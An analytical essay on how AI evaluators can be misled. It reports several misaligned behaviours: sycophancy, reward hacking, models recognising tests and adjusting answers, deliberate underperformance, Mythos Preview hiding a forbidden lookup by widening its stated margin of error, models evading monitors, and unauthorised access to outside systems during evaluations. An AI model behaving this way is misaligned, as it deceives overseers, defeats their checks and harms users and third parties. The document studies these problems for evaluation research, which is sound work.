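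Google's reviewers, who included ethicists and technologists, told him the evidence did not support his claim. In June he went public through *The Washington Post*. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July, calling his claims wholly unfounded. A company spokesman argued that such systems imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences.

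Lemoine had a lot of experience with LaMDA, but all of it came from conversation. He had never learned whether any earlier judgment of this kind was right, because nobody has confirmed whether any AI system is sentient. His main evidence was that LaMDA claimed to have feelings, but an insentient model would be likely to do the same after being trained, as LaMDA was, on human writing, in which people constantly describe their feelings. If a sentient and an insentient model would be equally likely to claim feelings, the claim should not change anyone's opinion about whether the model is sentient.

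The wording of his questions made this problem worse. Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and its answer was yes. When the *Post* reporter Nitasha Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, its answer was no. Lemoine said she got a robot's answer because she had treated it like a robot. By that reasoning, neither answer could count against his belief. Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, interviewed GPT-3 about what it was like to be a squirrel and showed how easily a model's answers follow such a premise.

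Scientists have no agreed theory of what makes something conscious, so better questions would not have settled the matter. Some theories require a system to broadcast information widely among its parts, which a computer could in principle do. Others require a living body, which would exclude every language model however it behaved. Researchers who study pain in animals watch for behaviour such as giving up food to get a painkiller. Such behaviour is stronger evidence of pain in a crab than in a language model, because the model has been trained on descriptions of how creatures in pain behave.

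Google's reviewers had no accepted test either. They knew how engineers had built LaMDA, which gave them a good ordinary explanation for its statements. This removed the reason to believe LaMDA was sentient, but it didn't prove that it wasn't. In late 2022 the philosopher David Chalmers thought it reasonable to put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious below 10%. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories and judged that no existing AI system was a strong candidate.

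Most specialists regard the LaMDA claim as a false alarm, and it very probably was. Later experience has supported them only indirectly. Developers have shown that they can train a chatbot to affirm or deny that it has feelings, which makes such statements even weaker evidence. But no amount of use could reveal whether a chatbot has feelings the way it reveals faults in a program. Lemoine said that no scientific framework existed for deciding this, and that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs.

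### GPT-4o and the testers who felt that something was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

GPT-4o was a familiar model that had already received several such updates, but OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before release, offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well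 also tried the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks", and some reported that it felt slightly off.

These testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no release test measured it. The company gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague complaint, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

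The numbers were precise, but they measured user approval rather than sycophancy. In an invented example, 50,000 ratings from each group show that users approve of 71% of the new model's answers and 70% of the old one's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, so users almost certainly like the new model's answers more. But people also tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would produce the same result. A larger trial would narrow the interval but still not reveal the sycophancy.

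OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this version. It suspected that these ratings had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests were a poor check on the training because they counted the same kind of ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and it thought each might have contributed to the fault.

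A calculation with invented figures shows how much weight the testers deserved. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault of behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Once they express unease, the chance of a fault is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

Suppose the A/B test then comes back positive. If faulty and sound updates are equally likely to please users, the chance of a fault stays at 25%. If the test can detect the fault, so that only 30% of faulty updates pass but 90% of sound ones do, a positive result brings the chance back down to 10%. OpenAI treated its test as if it could detect the fault, but for sycophancy it was closer to a test that faulty and sound updates pass equally often.

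Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and trials over the vibe checks. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. However, giving testers a veto could block many sound updates. With the invented figures, three out of every four updates that made them uneasy would be sound. A less drastic response is to ask the uneasy testers for examples and build a test around what they find.

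This was a clear case of false reassurance, and users exposed it unusually fast. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and flattery is easy to notice in ordinary conversation. A fault that appeared only in rare circumstances, or that its victims enjoyed, could have lasted much longer.

### A higher risk rating for models that had not changed

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misalignment in its models will lead to a catastrophe. Its rating for 2026 changed only once in name.

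| Date in 2026 | Models assessed | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | All models as of 15 July | Low |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 based its judgment on experience with earlier models, tests of the new one and limits on what it could do unnoticed. By April, Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed much risk with Mythos Preview, but warned that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models. Even so, its July verdict on Opus 5 was as favourable as before.

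Six days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". The new rating covered the models it had in mid-July, before the disclosure, so the increase reflected new knowledge about existing models.

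Anthropic explained that the higher rating reflected increased uncertainty, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower one. Both can be true because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, a risk estimate must include the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1% if it is flawed. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the total risk is about 0.02%. If unexpected incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the total rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as much, even though the argument is unchanged.

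Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the higher rating but found the reasoning behind it too complacent. Anthropic's case relied partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour by monitoring its models, but it had noticed these incidents only in a retrospective review that it began after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Anthropic had rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as low. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if the labels mean the same throughout, the overall risk could not have been "very low".

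The behaviour itself was less of a surprise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its evaluators had seen the tendencies before release, but they had not foreseen how the models would act on them outside the intended limits of a test.

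No catastrophe has followed, so the earlier rating has not been proved wrong about that risk, although a rare catastrophe would probably not have occurred yet. But the incidents showed that Anthropic had been too confident that it knew what its models were doing, and in that respect the rating was falsely reassuring.

The rating is also too coarse to show smaller changes. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of acting without detection. In one of these tests, it went undetected in 22% of attempts when it did not reason in writing first, and in 13.9% when it did. Mythos Preview had gone undetected in 15% of attempts, but against a weaker monitor. Anthropic judged that the better monitor roughly offset the model's greater ability to avoid detection, and kept the rating at "low". The rating might well have stayed at "low" even if Anthropic had concluded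 that the risk had risen by half.

The disclosures also seem to have affected the company's conduct. Axios reported in mid-August that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By late September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

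### Prevented harm, famous cases and luck

Counting such outcomes is not enough to score evaluators, because prevented harm can't be observed. Suppose evaluators judge 100 systems, 20 of which are dangerous. They withhold 15 dangerous systems and 10 safe ones, and release the other 75, of which 5 cause harm. Outsiders see only that 25 systems were withheld and that 5 of the 75 released systems caused harm. They would see the same if all 25 withheld systems had been safe, in which case the evaluators would have caught none of the dangerous systems rather than three quarters of them.

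A partial intervention also makes it harder to tell whether an early judgment was right. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 may have led some websites to prepare for machine-written spam, although there is no good evidence of how many did. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o after a few days, so nobody knows how a year of its advice would have affected people who relied on it.

These four episodes were also chosen for their fame, so they cannot show whether false alarms are more common than false reassurance. People remember GPT-2 because withholding a model was unusual, and LaMDA because the claim about it was astonishing. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, but the public knows what testers thought only of the one that went wrong. Their unease about that update would be much more informative if they had approved of the others than if they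 had been just as uneasy about them.

Even a correct judgment may have been luck. Suppose one forecaster gave GPT-2 a 10% chance of causing serious misuse and another gave it 50%. The absence of serious misuse favours the first forecaster by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.5). Five independent cases like this, all without misuse, would favour that forecaster by about 19 to 1, but evaluators of first-of-their-kind systems rarely get five comparable cases.

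This comparison also requires forecasters to state probabilities, and developers seldom do. OpenAI gave no probability for the misuse it feared. Cotra observes that AI companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could clearly verify or falsify. When a company calls a risk "low" and nothing happens, its evaluators may have judged the risk correctly, or they may have overestimated or underestimated it a hundredfold.

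The verdict can also depend on its timing. By September 2026, Anthropic's newer models had returned to the old pace of improvement, and the company concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview had probably been a one-off. METR, however, estimated in November that the pace had doubled.

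## How an evaluated system could exploit an uncertain evaluator

A system can exploit gaps in its evaluators' knowledge even if nobody intends it to. OpenAI, for example, trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly on users' approval and then checked it with trials that also measured approval, so the training could raise the model's test results without improving its behaviour. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or deliberately underperform. Any of these makes a test result weaker evidence than it seems, and evaluators who have never seen a similar system have little basis for estimating how much weaker.

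### What a pass is worth

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked how far someone can sway a listener who knows about the attempt and reasons perfectly. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must then report the result truthfully. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50%. The prosecutor can win a conviction in 60% of cases by choosing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and sometimes incriminates the innocent.

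The same numbers apply to an evaluator who gives a new system a 30% chance of being safe and approves at 50%. Without a test, this evaluator approves nothing. With a perfect test, the evaluator would approve 30% of systems. Now suppose that safe systems always pass, while unsafe ones pass with probability q, the false-pass rate. The chance that a system that passed is safe is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

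The chance that an approved system is safe falls to exactly 50% when q, the share of unsafe systems that pass, is 3/7, or about 43%. The evaluator then approves 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of systems. Out of 100 systems, 30 are safe and pass, 30 are unsafe and pass, and 40 are unsafe and fail. The evaluator knows that half of the approved systems are unsafe but still approves them because each pass just meets the bar. If the bar is the point where the expected benefit of approval equals the expected harm, the test leaves the evaluator no better off than rejecting every system.

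That evaluator at least knew the false-pass rate. An evaluator who believes the rate is 10% will calculate 0.3/0.37 and conclude that any system that passes has an 81% chance of being safe, whatever the true rate is.

| True false-pass rate | Systems that pass | Passing systems that are safe | What the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 81% | 81% |
| 43% | 60% | 50% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 81% |

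Demanding more certainty before approval does not protect an evaluator who is wrong about the false-pass rate. If the evaluator knows the rates and approves only systems that are at least 90% likely to be safe, at least nine in ten approved systems must be safe. Only 30% of all systems are safe, so the evaluator can approve at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, and the false-pass rate can be no higher than about 5%. But an evaluator who believes the rate is 3% will consider each passing system 93% likely to be safe and approve it. If the true rate is 43%, this evaluator again approves 60% of systems, half of them unsafe. An evaluator who believes the rate is 10% will reject even the safe systems, because it will consider a passing system only 81% likely to be safe.

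The evaluator can't identify the mistake from the pass rate alone. If 60% of systems pass when only 37% should, the test could be worse than the evaluator thought, but the result would also fit a false-pass rate of 10% if 56% of the systems were safe. With a single first-of-its-kind system, the evaluator sees only one pass and has no pass rate to examine.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor settles on the investigation beforehand and cannot hide or alter its result. They also assume that the judge knows how the investigation works, shares the prosecutor's starting probability and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

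The developer is in some ways closer to the prosecutor than the AI system is, because the system does not normally choose its own tests. Developers often select the tests and gain from approval, although they also lose if an unsafe product harms people. The system affects the result only through its behaviour, which need not produce a false-pass rate of 3/7, and nobody tells the evaluator the actual rate. METR was questioning this rate when it doubted whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

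The starting probability is just as uncertain when evaluators do not agree on a reference class. If the false-pass rate is 3/7, a pass raises the estimated chance that the system is safe from 10% to 21% for one evaluator, and from 60% to 78% for another. They could disagree about whether to approve the system even if they agreed on everything about the test.

Unlike the judge, real evaluators can also gather more evidence themselves. If an unsafe system has a 3/7 chance of passing each of two tests, independently, then passing both raises the chance of safety from 30% to 70%. But if the system passes because it recognises both as tests, the second pass may add no evidence. Safety is also rarely a yes-or-no matter, since a system can be safe for drafting letters and unsafe for running a power station. The calculation shows how badly an unknown false-pass rate can mislead an evaluator who does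 everything else right, but these differences mean it doesn't predict how often evaluators will approve unsafe systems.

### Training that rewards whatever raters approve

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the training rewards that kind of answer as much as a right one. This can happen even if the model has no goal of deceiving anyone.

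In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on human raters. One small open model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. The researchers had reliable answer keys for both tasks, so they could count how often people approved wrong work.

For the questions, the researchers trained the model in two ways, once on evaluations of this same task and once on general preferences from users of a chatbot website. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest checks in a larger set. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple checks per program. Passing the two checks was a fairly good substitute for human ratings, since it correlated with human verdicts (0.59)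 about as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and did not know whether the work came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues calculated false passes only on items the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison covered the same questions.

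| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False passes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest checks | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, people choosing between two answers ended up wrong more than half the time. They also reported more confidence in their wrong approvals, but this is hard to interpret because the pay scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

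Suppose half of a model's answers are right and raters approve 80% of the right ones, both before and after training. If training raises the false-pass rate from 41% to 65%, the chance that an approved answer is right falls from 66% to 55%, barely above the 50% chance for an unreviewed answer. An evaluator who had carefully measured the raters on the untrained model would still assume 66%.

The time limits explain some of these errors. A typical passage would take about fifteen minutes to read at a normal pace, so people with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Evaluators who have weeks are better placed, but they must also skim if a model produces more work than they can read. The evaluations behind the first row's reward came from people without a time limit, so haste does not explain all the errors. The programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look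 for but were not correct more often. Looking for those mistakes therefore became a less reliable way for the students to judge programs, much as spelling mistakes were a poor clue for readers of GPT-3.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work it had identified deliberately flawed programs almost perfectly, but here it did no better than chance. Evaluators and detectors that catch planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that arise in training, if the two kinds look different.

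### Later studies of approval

The models in that experiment are long out of date, and training methods have changed since. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other settings. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, claims without evidence, and true statements that give a false impression. Someone who looked only at the satisfaction scores would have seen a clear improvement.

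Raters can also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined preference data collected by Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

Wen's raters were judging questions that had correct answers, but people rating how harmful something is may have no settled opinion for the training to capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings and found that their inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A developer who trains on such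 data may teach the model the quirks of one group of raters, and an evaluator who then hires similar raters will tend to find that the model behaves well.

In all these studies, people rated outputs they could not easily check. This problem mostly disappears when a computer can run a program through a thorough set of tests, because training on the results rewards programs that work.

### How often models recognise a test

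Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term does not imply that the model has experiences. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning, as in "this looks like a test", or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity.

Anthropic looked for stated and unstated awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview, using simulated conversations designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and a tool that summarises its internal activity in words. After removing conversations that openly mentioned testing, Anthropic found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unstated. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83% showed no sign of awareness.

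About 29% of conversations contained unstated awareness, which is higher than the share of turns because one suspicious turn is enough for a conversation to count. Anthropic also examined 465 records of its staff's ordinary coding work with the model and found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Per turn, the signs were about 25 times as common in tests as in this ordinary use. Some of that difference may come from the subject matter, because the tests involved dramatic situations and the coding work did not. Anthropic noted that real high-stakes situations might also make the model suspect a test.

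In November 2026 Anthropic reported that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, a judge found that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and the judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as a link.

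The 29% for Mythos Preview counts any unstated sign of awareness in a conversation, while the 43% counts only awareness that appears to have shaped a choice. Because the measures differ, the true change could be larger or smaller than 14 points. The four figures on the newer scale are comparable and suggest an increase.

Models from several companies show awareness of being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, these companies' models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80% on the same test, far above Anthropic's figures for its later models. Measured awareness depends heavily on how artificial the test looks, and the score was probably higher because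 the laboratory used a well-known test with fictional scenarios that are easy to recognise.

OpenAI has similarly found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarised a news report on 3 December. The models may then give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use and runs other AI agents that search for misbehaviour, so it does not depend on fixed tests alone.

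A model can become more aware that it is being tested even if developers don't train it to. In a March 2026 study published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the company's o3 model through a stage of training meant only to make it more capable. The model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing in 2% of alignment tests before this stage and 20.6% after it, although the training included no such tests. In tests of ability, the model also reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor its work. Their explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards in many kinds of tasks.

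### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
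|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who used only the labelled version would conclude that cheating had fallen by 87% from one model to the next, while the unlabelled version shows a fall of 40%. The evaluator could not have known about this gap from the labelled test alone.

The post describes its findings as very tentative. The figures come from a single task, and peralice chose the line because it seemed the most revealing of several changes tried on earlier models. But other observations support the findings. Fable 5.2 almost never took the shortcut in most of the other honeypots, and averaged about 10% across the set, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit weaknesses and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The honeypots may therefore have made the newer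 model look more honest than it was.

Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. When Anthropic did this to an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour in the company's tests increased moderately. The model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a comparable result for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

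These experiments are better evidence of causation than a comparison of aware and unaware conversations, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. Anthropic also suppressed unrelated activity as a control. But a model may use overlapping activity to recognise a fake scenario and a suspicious request. Suppressing that activity could then make the model more willing to help a criminal because it is worse at recognising suspicious requests, rather than because it is less aware of being tested.

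Recognizing a test can also distort a system's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research test it was taking and obtained the answers. An evaluator who treated those answers as ordinary research results would have overestimated the model's research skill, though the cases did show that it could identify the test and get the answers.

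### The reply that awareness need not matter

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, just as a driver already under the limit has no reason to slow down for a speed camera. Anthropic accepts in its published principles for Claude that it may notice a test, and asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is observing.

The strongest evidence for this reply comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study of six models. The study compared how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

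All six models also did worse in the tests than in real use. This is the opposite of a false pass, because the tests made the models look less safe than they were. The gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose in what they wrote. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

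This result may be consistent with the one for Fable 5.2. In the added line, peralice announced a test and also said that it measured behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. Both findings would follow if behaviour depends on the model's guess about what evaluators want. That would also explain why OpenAI's earlier study found reasoning about graders alongside both good and bad behaviour. In a scenario about reporting honestly to a safety board, that reasoning became more common during training, while the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it started.

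The reply is therefore correct, and a high rate of awareness does not by itself discredit a test. But the reply does not help an evaluator decide whether a particular model is one of the consistent ones.

### Why the change is hard to see without a baseline

To measure how much a test changes a model's behaviour, an evaluator needs to know how the model behaves outside tests. If people have used a model for months, its developer can compare its test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Hardly any such records exist before release, and records from earlier models are a doubtful substitute if the new model recognises tests better than they did.

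An unlabelled test can't supply the missing baseline either, because the model may still suspect that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 may have suspected this in some of the runs without the extra line, and its rate in real work could be higher or lower than 34%. Comparing runs with and without the line measures the effect of adding the line, which is smaller than the effect of recognising a test if the model often recognises tests unaided. If a model recognised every honeypot immediately, the two rates would match even if it behaved quite differently in real use. An evaluator could mistake that match for evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

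Counting the conversations in which a model shows awareness of being tested leaves a similar gap. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2 of 100 test conversations, neither of them among the 43 in which it shows awareness. Its rate of harmful action without awareness would be 2% if awareness never affected its behaviour, and 45% if awareness prevented a harmful action in all 43. The counts don't show where the true rate lies between these figures.

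This is essentially cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic reported how often awareness appeared to influence a choice, but gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model that remarks on a suspected test and one that drops a harmful plan in response could both score 6 or higher. The experiment on Mythos Preview shows that at least a partial estimate is possible. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

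Outside evaluators can rarely do the same, because the records of real use are private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on its alignment research blog that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. An independent evaluator may therefore have to take the developer's word for how large the gap is.

Developers can build an approximate baseline before release by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes anonymised conversations from a recent release and has the new model continue them. These look much less like tests than invented scenarios do. However, the conversations come from people using an older model. If the new model can work alone for days, its users will probably give it tasks that no one would have given its predecessor, and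 the replay will contain few of them. The method should work best for a model that people will use much like the last one.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can, makes it harder for evaluators to rule out an ability. Better tools and instructions can reveal an ability that evaluators would otherwise miss, but they may not help if the model is failing on purpose.

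Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model that has it and tries to pass fails 5% of the time. After one failed attempt, the chance that the model has the ability depends on how often a model with the ability would fail on purpose.

| Able models that fail on purpose | Chance of the ability after one failure |
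|---|---|
| Never | 1.2% |
| 10% of the time | 3.5% |
| 50% of the time | 12% |
| Always | 20% |

In the last row, the evaluator learns nothing, because every model fails whether or not it has the ability. An evaluator who assumed honest effort would report 1.2% and consider the question nearly settled.

Repeating the test helps if the model underperforms only occasionally. An able model that deliberately fails a random 10% of its attempts will succeed on most of the others, and a single success shows that it has the ability. But if the model deliberately fails every time it meets this kind of test, repetition won't reveal the ability. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a model underperforms consistently in some recognisable situation, which the average rate of underperformance does not show.

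The March study from OpenAI gives one such average. In one scenario, o3 answered questions after learning that a high score would stop the company from releasing it. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model. Mentions of graders and oversight also rose, from 23.5% to 54.5%. The model seemed to underperform at least partly because of the consequences for its release, and the behaviour persisted when researchers varied the scenario in many ways.

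The scenario was artificial because it stated a reason to do badly that evaluators would not normally give a model. o3 did not underperform in the other 89% of samples, so evaluators who gave it several attempts would probably have seen what it could do. The result shows that a released model could underperform deliberately without anyone instructing it to. But it is weak evidence about how often this happens in real tests of dangerous abilities, or in models newer than o3.

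The same study shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. In a scenario that pressed the model to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7% between the end of capability training and release. Mentions of graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have other reasons that it stopped writing down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

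A model can also misrepresent how it arrived at a good result. During one task, Mythos Preview accidentally came across an answer that its instructions had told it not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and Anthropic found that it had stated a wider margin of error than necessary to avoid suspicion. An evaluator who saw only the submission would have believed that the model had solved the problem itself and was as uncertain as it claimed. Anthropic could tell otherwise because the model's written reasoning mentioned its plan to widen the margin.

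Underperformance is easiest to notice in an ability that earlier models had. If a model's predecessor solved 60% of a set of security tasks and the new model solves 40%, evaluators will want to know why, because newer models rarely get worse at such tasks. But if every earlier model failed, evaluators will expect the new one to fail too. A first-of-its-kind system is most likely to have abilities its predecessors lacked, and if it deliberately failed tests of those abilities, its results would look like theirs.

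## Ways to calibrate evaluators in advance, and how they have been tested

Evaluators could adjust their judgments for a system's possible deception or flattery if they knew how often such systems fool them. They cannot learn this from a first-of-its-kind system before they have to judge it, but they can practise on other cases where someone already knows the answer or soon will.

### Searching for planted flaws

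In an audit with a planted flaw, one team trains a flaw into a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The second team's success rate is a rough estimate of how often it would catch a real flaw.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such an exercise at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automated raters that developers use in training, even when those scores were biased in silly ways. The researchers invented 52 such biases, including one toward recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only converse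 with the model, did not.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of the teams' skill. Still, the result should worry outside evaluators, whose access is often closer to the fourth team's. The successful teams were also helped by training data that described the preferences they were looking for, an advantage they would lack with a fault that arose naturally.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.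 The best extra tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the target model to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the figure to 22.3%.

Some tools revealed good clues when the researchers tried them separately, but they did not help the investigator. It either used the tools too little or could not tell clues from noise. An organisation should therefore test its evaluators and their tools together.

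Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half of the models had learned it from documents describing it, and half from sample conversations. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded on about 85% of the models trained on documents. Since the overall rate was 58%, it must have succeeded on only about 31% of those trained on conversations.

Suppose an auditor suspects with 20% probability that a new model has a hidden fault, and never accuses a sound model. If the auditor catches 85% of faults, a clean audit lowers the suspicion to

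(0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8) ≈ 3.6%.

If the auditor catches 31%, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to about 15%. An auditor who had practised on the easier models would report a lower figure with some confidence, though 15% might be right.

A natural fault could be harder to find than either kind of planted one. For example, the detector that Wen and colleagues tried worked only on planted flaws. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. It might do so often, because it gets ten guesses per model.

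### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

When evaluators have to estimate a probability, an organisation can first check their estimates on questions whose answers it knows. The mathematician Roger Cooke turned this idea into a procedure around 1990. Each expert answers seed questions about quantities that the organisers know and the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the ranges should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the seed questions.

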